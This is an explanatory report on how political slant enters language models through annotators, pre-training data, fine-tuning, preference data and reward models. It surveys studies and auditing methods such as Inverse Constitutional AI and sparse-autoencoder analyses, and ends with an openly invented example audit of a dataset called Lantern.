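| Role | Question for annotators | Who should answer it | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer best fits company policy? | People who apply the policy accurately | Guidelines and screening tests |
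| Evidence about facts | Is this claim about job losses accurate? | People who know the research | Expertise, with politics as a check for bias |
| Evidence about opinion | Would most people find this answer fair? | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | Politics, compared with the public's |
| Authority | Should the model recommend a policy at all? | A random or representative sample | Politics, and whether the developer can overrule the panel |

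Coyne would usually give annotators authority over political controversies, because reasonable people disagree about them, no independent standard settles them, and the decisions affect the wider public. The panel would act as a "mini-legislature". Removing members for disagreeing with the developer's staff would defeat its purpose, and low agreement would reflect real political differences rather than poor work. On this view, publishing the panel's politics is essential because its authority depends on its resemblance to the public.

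There is still a reasonable case for leaving such decisions to the developer, which Coyne partly accepts. The developer then remains responsible for them and cannot blame its annotators for a slanted model. It also has some right to decide how its own product responds. The drawback is that a few employees decide how millions of people hear about abortion or taxes.

Coyne's main example of a political controversy is whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He accepts that there is a fact of the matter but still wants democratic input on whether to refuse. The risk in this proposal is that a representative panel might vote to have the model withhold a well-established fact. It would be safer to settle who won by evidence and to reserve the panel's authority for questions about values. This fits his broader advice to split annotation into separate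 tasks and give each the role that suits it.

No large developer is known to have given a public panel binding power over its model's politics. OpenAI took a step in that direction by surveying more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. According to its *Collective alignment* (2025), respondents largely agreed with OpenAI's Model Spec, and the company made some changes where they didn't. OpenAI decided what to change, so the respondents supplied evidence about public opinion but had no authority in Coyne's sense.

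When an AI model does the judging, the developer has no annotators whose politics it could disclose. For Constitutional AI, Coyne sees the written principles as an extension of the developers' judgment, while the judging model interprets them using what it learned in pre-training. A political slant could enter through the principles or through the model's interpretation of them. Because the split between human and AI labels is unknown, outsiders can't tell how much human annotators' politics still matter for the newest models.

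Many developers may not have decided which role they want annotators to play. InstructGPT's annotators were told to make answers "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that an annotator could take this to mean they should apply company policy, report what the public would think, or use personal judgment. If annotators interpret the instruction differently, the labels mix all three. When 65% of annotators then favour a higher minimum wage, even the developer can't tell whether they were expressing their own politics or guessing at the company's.

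Leaving the annotators' role vague can also help a company avoid blame. Coyne warns that a developer might present its model as the product of independent human judgment when its own instructions and screening determined the result. Suppose a company announces that a politically balanced panel chose its model's answers on immigration. Even if the panel was balanced, the claim would mislead if the company had told every member which answers to prefer.

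## Which stage of training produces the slant?

A developer could publish every comparison its annotators made and still leave a model's political slant unexplained, because the slant may come from the pre-training text. That text contains far more argument about the minimum wage, for example, than any set of preference data. The stage that produced the slant determines whether a critic looking for the cause should ask about the web pages and news sites used in pre-training or the example answers and comparisons used in post-training. Researchers disagree about which stage is responsible, partly because it is hard to measure the politics of a model that hasn't yet learned to answer questions.

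### Before and after post-training

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave an early answer in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans, and put them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Some were base models, which have had only pre-training, and the others had further training on human feedback. For each question, they measured how far a model's probabilities for the options would have to shift to match a given group's answers, with a score of 1 for a perfect match.

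| Model | Training | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (OpenAI) | Base | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | Human feedback | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 |
| j1-grande (AI21) | Base | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.786 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21) | Human feedback | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.788 |

The scores support a weaker claim than Fulay and colleagues' later summary of this work, which was that base models start further right and move left with fine-tuning. The base models matched moderates best, and matched conservatives only slightly better than liberals, if at all. OpenAI's tuned model matched liberals better than conservatives, but it matched both groups worse than the base model did. It usually gave one answer, such as approval of Joe Biden, a probability above 99%, whereas real liberals disagree with one another. AI21's tuned model moved in the same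 direction, but by so little that Santurkar and colleagues grouped it with the base models.

OpenAI's tuned models best matched groups that resembled the annotators who had worked on InstructGPT. Santurkar and colleagues declined to conclude that the annotators were the cause, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or the workforce behind the models they tested.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) later compared Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all open models, before and after post-training in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They asked each version policy questions from a large American election survey and placed the answers on a scale built from the survey's human respondents, on which strong Democrats averaged −3.06 in 2022. On that year's questions, the Falcon and Qwen base models were near the centre and Llama's was already at −1.73, while all three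 tuned versions were near −2.75. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces the lean or greatly amplifies it.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached a similar conclusion about favouritism between countries. They asked seven pairs of base and tuned models which side had acted more justifiably in incidents such as one country shooting down another's aircraft. Qwen's base model was close to neutral about China, but the tuned version favoured it by odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the model in the direction they associated with its developer's country or region, though with so few pairs that could easily be chance. Qwen was also the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China.

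### Whether a base model near the centre is neutral

A base model can score near the centre because it has no lean or because it is bad at answering surveys. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose whichever option came first. They checked that the other three gave mostly the same answers when the order of the options changed. But a model that tended to say "support" whatever the policy would pass that check and still score near the centre, because it would support liberal and conservative policies alike.

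Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that post-training might either create a preference or make the model better at expressing one it already had. Their Qwen result is some evidence that post-training creates one, because the base model put nearly all its probability on the permitted answers and still showed no clear preference.

A model's answers can also average out to the political center when individual answers are strongly partisan in opposite directions. In *The Neutral Mask*, Wendy Tam gave the same unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The base model wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people" and that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". After post-training, the model described Medicare for All neutrally and gave arguments on both sides of the abortion debate.

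Tam also measured the models' internal activity along a direction that separates Republican politicians' tweets from Democratic ones. Across 84 prompts, the spread of scores was about 70% smaller after post-training. She argues that the partisan structure was in the model before post-training, and that post-training stopped it from affecting the output but didn't remove it. The evidence is limited to one small model. Because she derived the direction from the tuned version, the base model's scores show how widely its activity varied but don't reliably show which party it favoured.

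The tuned Llama 8B gave balanced answers when it could write freely, while the tuned Llama 70B answered like a strong Democrat when it had to choose "support" or "oppose". Tam suggests that earlier researchers may have created some of the apparent left lean by forcing models to choose. If so, comparing survey scores before and after post-training partly measures how a model behaves when it can't give both sides.

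### Counting political documents

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined training data directly in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three models with open, non-overlapping pre-training data. Only OLMo 3 also had open post-training data they could use.

The researchers drew random samples of 200,000 to 500,000 documents from each large dataset and processed OLMo 3's preference data in full. They excluded non-English text and the code and mathematics parts of the pre-training data. Two language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, which included everything unpolitical.

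| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3 fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
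| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3 preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Every dataset has more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, and the imbalance is largest in the post-training data. But the pre-training set, Dolma 3, takes up about 4 terabytes and the fine-tuning set 3 gigabytes, so pre-training includes thousands of times as much political text.

The direction of the imbalance is fairly secure, because Ceron and colleagues found the same imbalance when they counted articles from left- and right-leaning news outlets in three of the pre-training datasets, without using the classifiers. Its size is less certain. On a test set of news articles, the classifiers found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher. However, political documents are so rare that even a low rate of false positives would matter. If the classifiers wrongly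 marked 1% of Dolma 3's neutral documents as left-leaning, these errors would make up about a quarter of its left-leaning total. The ratio of 6.28 also depends on only 523 right-leaning documents, and it would fall to about 4 if the classifiers missed another 300.

Ceron and colleagues give a ratio for preference data but don't report separate figures for chosen and rejected answers. A set full of left-leaning answers could still push a model to the right if most of them were rejected.

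### The match between data and model

Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with what the models say. They used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, such as one calling for free childcare at least three days a week. They put each statement to a model in six wordings, with 12 sets of instructions, 30 times each, which gives 2,160 answers per statement. From these they calculated the model's stance on eight policy issues, including welfare, migration and environmental protection, from −1 (always against) to 1 (always for). Another language model labelled which training documents supported or opposed the same policies, and the stance of a dataset was

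(supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

The stances of data and models correlated closely across issues, at 0.88 on average (1 is a perfect correlation). For OLMo 3, the correlation was already 0.91 to 0.92 in the base model, then 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.93 after preference training. Ceron and colleagues take this as a sign that pre-training had already established the match. Pythia's correlation was only 0.66 and could not be distinguished from zero, because the model gave many invalid answers.

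These high correlations are less informative than they sound, and each is based on only eight points. The labels for documents' stances were right about 77% of the time on average, and two human annotators agreed well on environmental protection but only moderately on financial policy. The researchers also point out that a correlation doesn't show that changing the data would change the model.

The correlations also can't show which stage matters most, because all six datasets lean the same way on nearly every issue. The four pre-training datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so OLMo 3's answers would probably match Falcon's data almost as well as its own. If OLMo 3's pre-training and fine-tuning data had leaned in opposite directions on some policies, the model's answers would have shown which had more influence.

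### Direction and strength

The findings of Ceron and colleagues and those of Aldahoul and colleagues can both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. A correlation measures whether two sets of stances follow the same pattern, regardless of how strong they are, while a survey score also depends on their strength. The example below uses invented stances.

| Issue | Training data | Base model | Tuned model |
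|---|---|---|---|
| Generous welfare | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.60 | −0.10 | −0.80 |

Both models correlate perfectly with the data, but in a survey the base model would look almost neutral and the tuned one strongly left-leaning. OLMo 3 behaved somewhat like this. Its base version had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight issues, and the later versions leaned in the same directions but with different strength.

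Post-training could strengthen a lean without adding any political content. Suppose a base model supports a higher minimum wage in 60% of its answers. If post-training teaches it to give its most likely answer, it will support the increase nearly every time. The 99% probabilities from OpenAI's tuned model would be consistent with this. None of these studies tested the explanation directly, and it can't fully explain the lean, because different fine-tuning data can move the same base model in different directions.

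### Example answers and comparisons

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen base models on two public datasets, WildChat and Alpaca, and tested them repeatedly during training. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and 72% of its relevant examples were neutral. Alpaca consists of machine-written tasks and answers, and 67% of its relevant examples supported the position in question. Neither dataset's makers set out to teach political views.

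The models' answers shifted toward the positions in their fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning one Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, and the shift was almost complete after 9% of the training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca instead raised the share of answers supporting immigration by 15 points. Naming the model that wrote the example answers, as a full disclosure would, could therefore be very informative.

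Ordinary preference data usually changed much less. After direct preference optimisation on UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset, support on abortion, immigration and climate change rose by 1 to 7 points. Bhatia and colleagues describe such changes as minimal. They attribute them to the chosen and rejected answers, which usually took much the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. But another method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 27 points.

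Bhatia and colleagues generated opposing answers to 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supportive answers as chosen, direct preference optimisation raised one model's support for immigration by 53 points. Similarly, in an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, replies favouring one party's views moved models towards that party. Reinforcement learning with a reward model barely changed the stances in Bhatia and colleagues' tests, which they attribute to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Lowering the penalty allowed larger shifts.

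The total number of political comparisons in a disclosure therefore matters less than the number that pair answers taking different sides. Lantern's record lists 1,200 prompts on contested political questions. If both answers to nearly all of them were balanced, the comparisons would probably have little effect on the model's opinions.

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between the stances in an earlier OLMo model's post-training data and the model's leanings on 32 US Supreme Court cases. But it found relevant documents for only 15 of the cases in the fine-tuning data and 10 in the preference data, so it could easily have missed a real connection.

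### Reward models that lean before they learn

Fulay and colleagues looked for a slant in reward models. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write TwinViews, a set of 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements, with each pair matched on topic and kept similar in style and length. Three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

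They then trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four sets of facts and three sizes of Pythia, and the left-leaning statements scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations. The lean was usually stronger in larger models.

Adding the coefficients in their analysis gives the gap on particular topics. The two columns are on different scales, so only the directions can be compared.

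| Topic | Ordinary preference data | Factual data |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Left by 1.37 | Left by 0.07 |
| Labour unions | Left by 0.67 | Left by 0.23 |
| Minimum wage | Left by 0.60 | Left by 0.01 |
| Death penalty | Left by 0.48 | Right by 0.15 |
| Taxation | Right by 0.13 | Right by 0.03 |

So the reward models trained on ordinary preferences favoured left-leaning statements about the minimum wage, while those trained on facts were close to neutral.

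Fulay and colleagues found very little politics in the factual training data (about 2% of one set and under 1% of the others) and removed it before training. They also tested whether the lean came from stylistic patterns in the data, such as a link between the word "not" and false statements. A simple model that counted short sequences of words showed a similar lean on only one of the four datasets, so style doesn't explain most of the result, and they did not determine what does.

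Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and a later experiment suggests that the lean may already have been in that starting model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and settings, then had them rank one-word answers to a request for "the greatest thing ever". Compared with the Gemma version, the Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher and words about relationships lower. Llama and Gemma already differed in this way before any post-training.

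More preference data reduced the difference but didn't always remove it. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then persisted. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the Llama and Gemma versions close together, and both still differed from a reward model built from Qwen.

If political leanings carry over in the same way, Fulay and colleagues' reward models may have leaned left before they were trained on any facts. All 12 started from Pythia models, so they amount to much less than 12 independent tests. Christian and colleagues didn't measure left-right leanings, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated. Training several different base models as reward models on the same facts would test it.

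This complicates the proposal to let auditors examine a reward model. If an auditor found that the model scored essays for a higher minimum wage above essays against it, the auditor could not assume that annotators had preferred the essays in favor. The developer would also need to disclose which base model it had started from and, ideally, let the auditor score the same essays with a second reward model, trained on the same comparisons but built from a different base model.

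### Slant from data that isn't openly political

The studies above mostly look for political content and test whether it affects the model. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, show that a model can also pick up a slant from examples that a search for political content would probably miss. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on small sets of questions and answers about one subject. The answers were defensible and measured in tone, and passed OpenAI's checks on fine-tuning data.

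They then asked about unrelated subjects, such as criminal justice, the environment and medicine. A language model scored each answer's lean from 0 to 1. The table shows the average shift from the original GPT-4.1.

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Academic economics, right-leaning | 200 | 0.186 to the right |
| Academic economics, left-leaning | 200 | 0.168 to the left |
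| Business and finance advice, right-leaning | 62 | 0.135 to the right |
| Business and finance advice, left-leaning | 62 | 0.131 to the left |
| Workplace advice emphasising structural causes | 50 | 0.152 to the left |

Even training on 100 answers that recommended country music moved the model to the right on other subjects, while answers that preferred pop, indie and hip-hop moved it to the left. Graham and colleagues call this ideological generalisation. They suspect that the model infers what kind of person would give such answers and then answers other questions as that person would, but they haven't established this.

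A version trained on deliberately balanced economics answers also shifted, ending up to the right of the original model. The original may have leaned left, or the answers may have been less balanced than intended. Either way, a developer can't assume that adding balanced examples will leave a model's politics unchanged.

These were small additions to a finished model, and the effect is probably weaker in the large mixtures that developers use. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of general-purpose data, the left-leaning economics model kept about half its shift, while the right-leaning one still shifted significantly in only 2 of 10 subject areas. The effect was also smaller in Gemma 3, and answers to OpinionQA's survey questions moved only slightly, though in the expected directions. The results apply most directly to a business that adapts a model with a few dozen of its own examples.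 A federal agency can ask a reseller about such fine-tuning, but a reseller that had trained its model on workplace advice could truthfully answer that none of the data was about politics.

A disclosure limited to openly political examples would therefore miss a possible source of slant. Lantern's record counts prompts on contested political questions, and that count might not include the workplace advice. Developers should instead list every source of fine-tuning data by subject, along with the instructions given to the people or models that wrote the answers. In this experiment, the instructions for the right-leaning economics answers described an economist who emphasised market efficiency. A critic would learn more from that description than from searching the answers for the names of parties and politicians.

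An auditor with confidential access could also use a simple check from Graham and colleagues, who put five training examples into a prompt for the original model and asked it about other subjects. Its answers tended to shift in the same direction as the fine-tuned model's, but usually by less, and on some subjects they hardly shifted even though the fine-tuned model's did. The check can therefore warn of a slant but can't rule one out. A developer can get a fuller picture by running the same bias test on the base model, again after fine-tuning and again after preference training. Publishing all three scores would show critics which stage to ask about without revealing any of the training data.

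## Can bias be found by inspecting preference data?

Publishing a preference dataset helps only if someone can work out what a model would learn from it, and such datasets are usually too long to read. Researchers have built tools that summarise a dataset automatically by finding which kinds of answer its annotators tended to choose. These tools detect some political preferences, but they are much better at detecting a preference for bullet points than a preference for left-leaning or right-leaning answers.

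### Inferring written principles

Constitutional AI starts with written principles and uses them to judge answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this backwards. They start with the judgments and look for a short list of principles that would reproduce them. The input is a set of labelled comparisons, and the procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads one comparison at a time and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
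2. A program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. A language model applies each principle to every comparison and votes for one answer or "not relevant".
5. The program drops principles that don't help to predict the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons. It ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes.

The output is the top few principles. To test them, the researchers give a language model only those principles and count how often its choices match the annotators'.

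In an invented example with six comparisons, the model proposes three principles: choose the answer that favours a larger role for government, choose the one that gives figures, or choose the one that presents both sides. The third never applies, because none of the answers presents both sides. The table shows the results for the other two.

| Question | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | "Larger role for government" | "Gives figures" |
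|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage? | Yes, with figures | No, without | Right | Right |
| Introduce rent control? | Yes, with figures | No, without | Right | Right |
| Cut corporation tax? | No, with figures | Yes, without | Right | Right |
| Make buses free? | Yes, without figures | No, without | Right | Not relevant |
| Privatise the post office? | Yes, with figures | No, without | Wrong | Right |
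| How long should I boil an egg? | "Eight minutes" | "Until it's done" | Not relevant | Right |

"Gives figures" scores 5 and "larger role for government" scores 3, so an auditor who published only the top principle would report that the annotators like evidence. But annotators who looked for figures first and otherwise favoured a larger role for government would have made the same six choices. So would annotators who cared only about figures and happened to pick free buses. To tell these two groups apart, the auditor needs more comparisons like the one about buses, where the answers are equally well supported and only the politics differ.

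Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several quite different lists of principles may fit the same labels equally well, and that a principle that fits may not be the one the annotators used. They argue that a harmful principle that fits is still worth knowing about, because a reward model could learn it from the same data.

The method can recover rules planted by researchers. On 30 artificial comparisons built from arbitrary rules such as "prefer cats over dogs", the inferred principles reproduced 87% of the choices. A harder test reversed every label in a set of human judgments, so the model had to infer and follow principles that went against its default preferences. GPT-4o reproduced 66% of the reversed labels when given the principles and 27% without them. A model with a political lean might therefore only partly set it aside when judging.

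Findeis and colleagues also searched public datasets for biases. They generated 400 principles from 1,000 comparisons, picked out the suspicious ones by hand, and tested those on about 13,000 comparisons. The table shows how often the political and related principles matched the annotators' choices, and roughly how many comparisons each principle applied to. Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public, and PRISM uses a deliberately diverse group of raters.

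| "Select the response that…" | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| "lacks neutrality in political matters" | 49.6% of 138 | 38.9% of 734 |
| "promotes divisive political statements" | 52.2% of 92 | 39.2% of 494 |
| "presents a one-sided argument" | 53.4% of 266 | 46.1% of 1,461 |
| "emphasizes neutrality over providing information" | 40.8% of 522 | 58.0% of 3,460 |

PRISM's annotators chose the more politically neutral answer about 61% of the time, while Chatbot Arena's users showed no clear preference. The choice of training dataset could therefore make a model more or less willing to take sides. Neither result shows whether the annotators leaned left or right, because the figures measure only how often they chose the more neutral answer. Annotators who always picked the divisive left-wing statement would produce the same figures as annotators who always picked the divisive right-wing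 one.

The method can also discard political principles. In Lantern, the invented dataset described earlier, only 3% of prompts concern contested political questions, so the 10% cutoff would remove every principle that applied only to them. Findeis and colleagues left out the cutoff when they searched for biases. An auditor could also run the method on the political comparisons alone. Even so, Findeis and colleagues warn that finding no harmful bias doesn't show that a dataset has none. Social and cultural biases are harder to detect than stylistic ones because they affect fewer comparisons and often have other possible explanations.

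### Finding the features that predict a choice

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a text's numerical representation into separately readable features. This method also starts with labelled comparisons.

1. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers subtract one answer's list from the other's and train the autoencoder on the differences. It learns 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair.
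2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the verdicts match its values well enough.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

Only the last step uses the labels. The first two show which preferences the dataset could measure. If both answers to every question about immigration are balanced, the labels can't show which side annotators favour. A developer could check for this before paying anyone to judge the answers.

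Movva and colleagues validated the features in several ways. Across five datasets, the features achieved an average of 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. Some annotators in one dataset had written down their reasons, and 60% of those reasons matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for random features.

The most political results come from PRISM.

| What the answer does | Change in its chance of being chosen | Share of pairs |
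|---|---|---|
| Gives substantive information about abortion when asked | +11 points | 4% |
| Keeps a neutral tone and avoids partisan language | +9 | 10% |
| Leaves out both sides' arguments | No clear effect | 12% |
| Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 22% |
| Won't express opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Lacks substantive information on Israel and Palestine | −18 | 2% |

PRISM's annotators apparently wanted calm answers with some content, and disliked both preaching and evasion. This seems to contradict the finding of Findeis and colleagues that the annotators preferred neutrality over information. But the judging model in that study treated this principle as relevant to 46% of PRISM's comparisons, so it may have counted any answer that sounded neutral. An auditor should read some of the comparisons behind a principle before publishing the principle.

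Another dataset, Community Alignment, illustrates the same point. Answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to be chosen, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the comparisons and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's question. One user had asked what to wear to a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the planet. The annotators' choice was sensible, but a reward model could still learn from such choices to penalise environmental arguments where they are relevant, which would be a political slant that none of the annotators held.

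The weight annotators gave to sustainability also varied with their politics, as did the weight they gave to four other features, including cultural or spiritual reflections. Movva and colleagues could test this because the Community Alignment dataset records who made each judgment and how that person described their politics. Few datasets would allow this test. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the available preference data usually include the prompt, the answers and the label, and often the time, but do not reliably identify the annotator.

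Movva and colleagues also showed that correcting a pattern they found in preference data changes what a reward model learns. Chatbot Arena's users strongly disliked refusals and often chose an answer that complied with a harmful request. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons where this feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46% on a safety test, up from 9%, and did about as well as before on everything else. An auditor could reverse labels for a political feature in the same way and measure how much the reward model's preferences changed.

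None of the 24 features that the method reliably described in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset, concerns politics. But together those features achieved only 30% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, so the method missed a lot. Thirty-two features for a whole dataset are also too few to cover many rare subjects. The method uses only the answers, not the prompts, so it can't by itself show whether an answer mentioned sustainability because someone had asked about it.

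Movva and colleagues compared their own method with Inverse Constitutional AI. Of the 50 features their method found, 43 helped to predict choices, against 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. They think the two methods complement each other, because the older one finds broader principles.

### Counting the values in a dataset

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) count the values that appear in a dataset instead of trying to explain the choices. They drew up a list of values from research in philosophy and the social study of technology, then labelled 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF by hand. On a trial set of 200, the five labellers' agreement score was 0.85, where 1 is perfect. The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on three whole datasets. People checked 500 of its labels and found 84% correct.

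The hand-labelled texts contained little political content. Justice and human or animal rights was the main value in 3.1% of them, and civility and tolerance in 7.6%, compared with 37% for seeking information and 31% for knowledge.

These figures are almost useless for detecting bias, because Obi and colleagues counted chosen and rejected texts together. The 3.1% would be the same whether annotators had chosen every appeal to human rights or rejected every one. Counting chosen and rejected texts separately would fix this. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens of each text, a few short paragraphs. In HH-RLHF, the chosen and rejected conversations are usually identical until the last reply, so in longer conversations the classifier probably never read the reply that annotators had judged.

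### What the reward model absorbed

A reward model doesn't learn every pattern in its data equally well, so an audit of the data alone can mislead. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined both the data and the reward model. It used the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF's training set and two versions of an open reward model, from before and after training on those comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo tagged every text for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the intended features, and the rest, such as eloquence, were ones a model might learn by accident. Both versions of the reward model then scored every text, and a regression estimated how much each feature changed the score.

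Harmlessness went from −0.85 points before training to +2.09 after, while eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Comparing the scores before and after training is the most useful part for a political audit, because it helps separate the annotators' effect from any lean the reward model inherited. The features Revel and colleagues discuss concern safety, privacy and style, so an auditor would have to add political ones, such as "argues for more government spending".

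The trained model still gave the rejected answer a higher score in 26% of comparisons. The paper's abstract says this figure covers only comparisons where GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the annotators, but in the results it covers the whole dataset. In 8% of comparisons, the earlier model scored the annotator's chosen answer higher but the trained model did not.

Revel and colleagues call this "alignment resistance", a term that probably makes it sound worse than it is. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so a reward model that matches 74% of choices may be doing roughly as well as such labels allow. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two responses as equally helpful and harmless in 73% of the pairs. Where it rated them differently, it agreed with the annotators in 86% of the pairs where both reward models did too, but in only 34% of those where neither did. Many of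 the "resisted" labels may therefore be mistakes or arbitrary choices. A political audit should still check whether the resisted labels lean one way, because a reward model that learned from annotators' left-leaning choices but not from their right-leaning ones would be more slanted than its data.

A reward model can also exaggerate a pattern in its training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares how strongly a feature correlates with human choices in the training data and with the reward model's choices. A weak correlation in the data and a strong one in the model's choices suggest that training amplified the pattern. An auditor could make the same comparison for political features.

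Style is likely to obscure politics in either place. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained an add-on for two Gemma models on the UltraFeedback dataset. The add-on could only turn readable features up or down, so the researchers could see what the training had changed. Switching off its changes to style and formatting features undid 58% of the improvement in the smaller model and 21% in the larger one, compared with 1% and 6% for features about ethics, safety and honesty. This fits the finding by Bhatia and colleagues that training on UltraFeedback with direct preference optimisation barely changed models' political stances. However, the add-on also wiped out the larger model's ability to solve maths problems, so ordinary training may work somewhat differently.

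### Reward models with readable scores

A developer could instead build a reward model whose scores explain themselves. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, place a sparse autoencoder inside the model, so that the score is a weighted sum of features:

r(x, y) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

Here z is how strongly a feature is present in the text and w is its weight. If a feature for "argues for government action" had a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.3, it would add 0.6 to the score. An auditor could read that weight directly, and the developer could set it to zero without changing the scores of texts that lack the feature. Zhang and colleagues report that their model also outperformed conventional reward models, so readable scores need not reduce accuracy.

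The main weakness is the feature descriptions, which GPT-4o writes after reading texts that activate each feature. One published feature is labelled "ethical considerations", which could cover a lot of politics. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a reward model from such features in an existing language model. The features it lists as most relevant to truthfulness include "WRONG, untrue remarks", but also "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". An auditor would have to test what a feature responds to before accusing anyone of rewarding it.

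A developer has to adopt these designs before training its reward model. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 forum post, describes a method for reward models that already exist. It trains an autoencoder on the model's activations to find the features that raise or lower the reward. This requires access to the model's internals, which developers guard more closely than its scores.

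### What an auditor would need

| Method | Comparisons | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | Yes, with labels | No |
| *What's In My Human Feedback?* | Yes, with labels for the last step only | No |
| *Value Imprint* | Text; labels only to separate chosen from rejected | No |
| *SEAL* | Yes, with labels | Scores from before and after training |
| Reward model with readable scores | No | Its features and weights |
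| Scoring paired political statements, as Fulay and colleagues did | No | Scores only |

An auditor could use any of these methods under a confidentiality agreement, but the published versions of several send text to OpenAI's models, which another developer would be unlikely to accept. The auditor could instead run open models on the developer's computers. Movva and colleagues repeated their analysis of HH-RLHF with an open embedding model and got very similar features. Inverse Constitutional AI needs little data, and its main tests on human judgments inferred the principles from only 65 comparisons.

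The results are also fairly safe to publish. A result such as "Asserts definitive opinions: −8 points" gives a rival nothing to train on and doesn't identify any annotator. Results for small groups of annotators are riskier, so the auditor should leave them out.

### A short audit report

Here is what an auditor might publish about Lantern. The numbers are invented, like the dataset.

| Item | Finding |
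|---|---|
| Political comparisons | 900 kept for training, 300 removed by the quality filter |
| Answers taking opposite sides | 270 of those kept, 120 of those removed |
| Left-leaning answer chosen, kept data | 157 of 270, or 58% (margin of error: 6 points) |
| The same, allowing for length and use of figures | 55% (margin of error: 7 points) |
| Left-leaning answer chosen, removed data | 54 of 120, or 45% |
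| Balanced answer chosen over a one-sided one | 210 of 300, or 70% |
| Reward model prefers the left-leaning essay in 400 matched pairs | 54% before training on Lantern, 63% after |
| Who decided which answers lean left | Four reviewers, two from each main US party; they agreed on 88% |
| Effect of annotators' politics | Not tested, since only 32 annotators stated theirs |
| Smallest lean the audit would usually detect | About 59% to 41% |

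The most useful finding is that the filter raised the share of comparisons in which annotators chose the left-leaning answer from 54% (211 of 390) to 58%. This may have been unintentional, and the developer could fix it without hiring new annotators.

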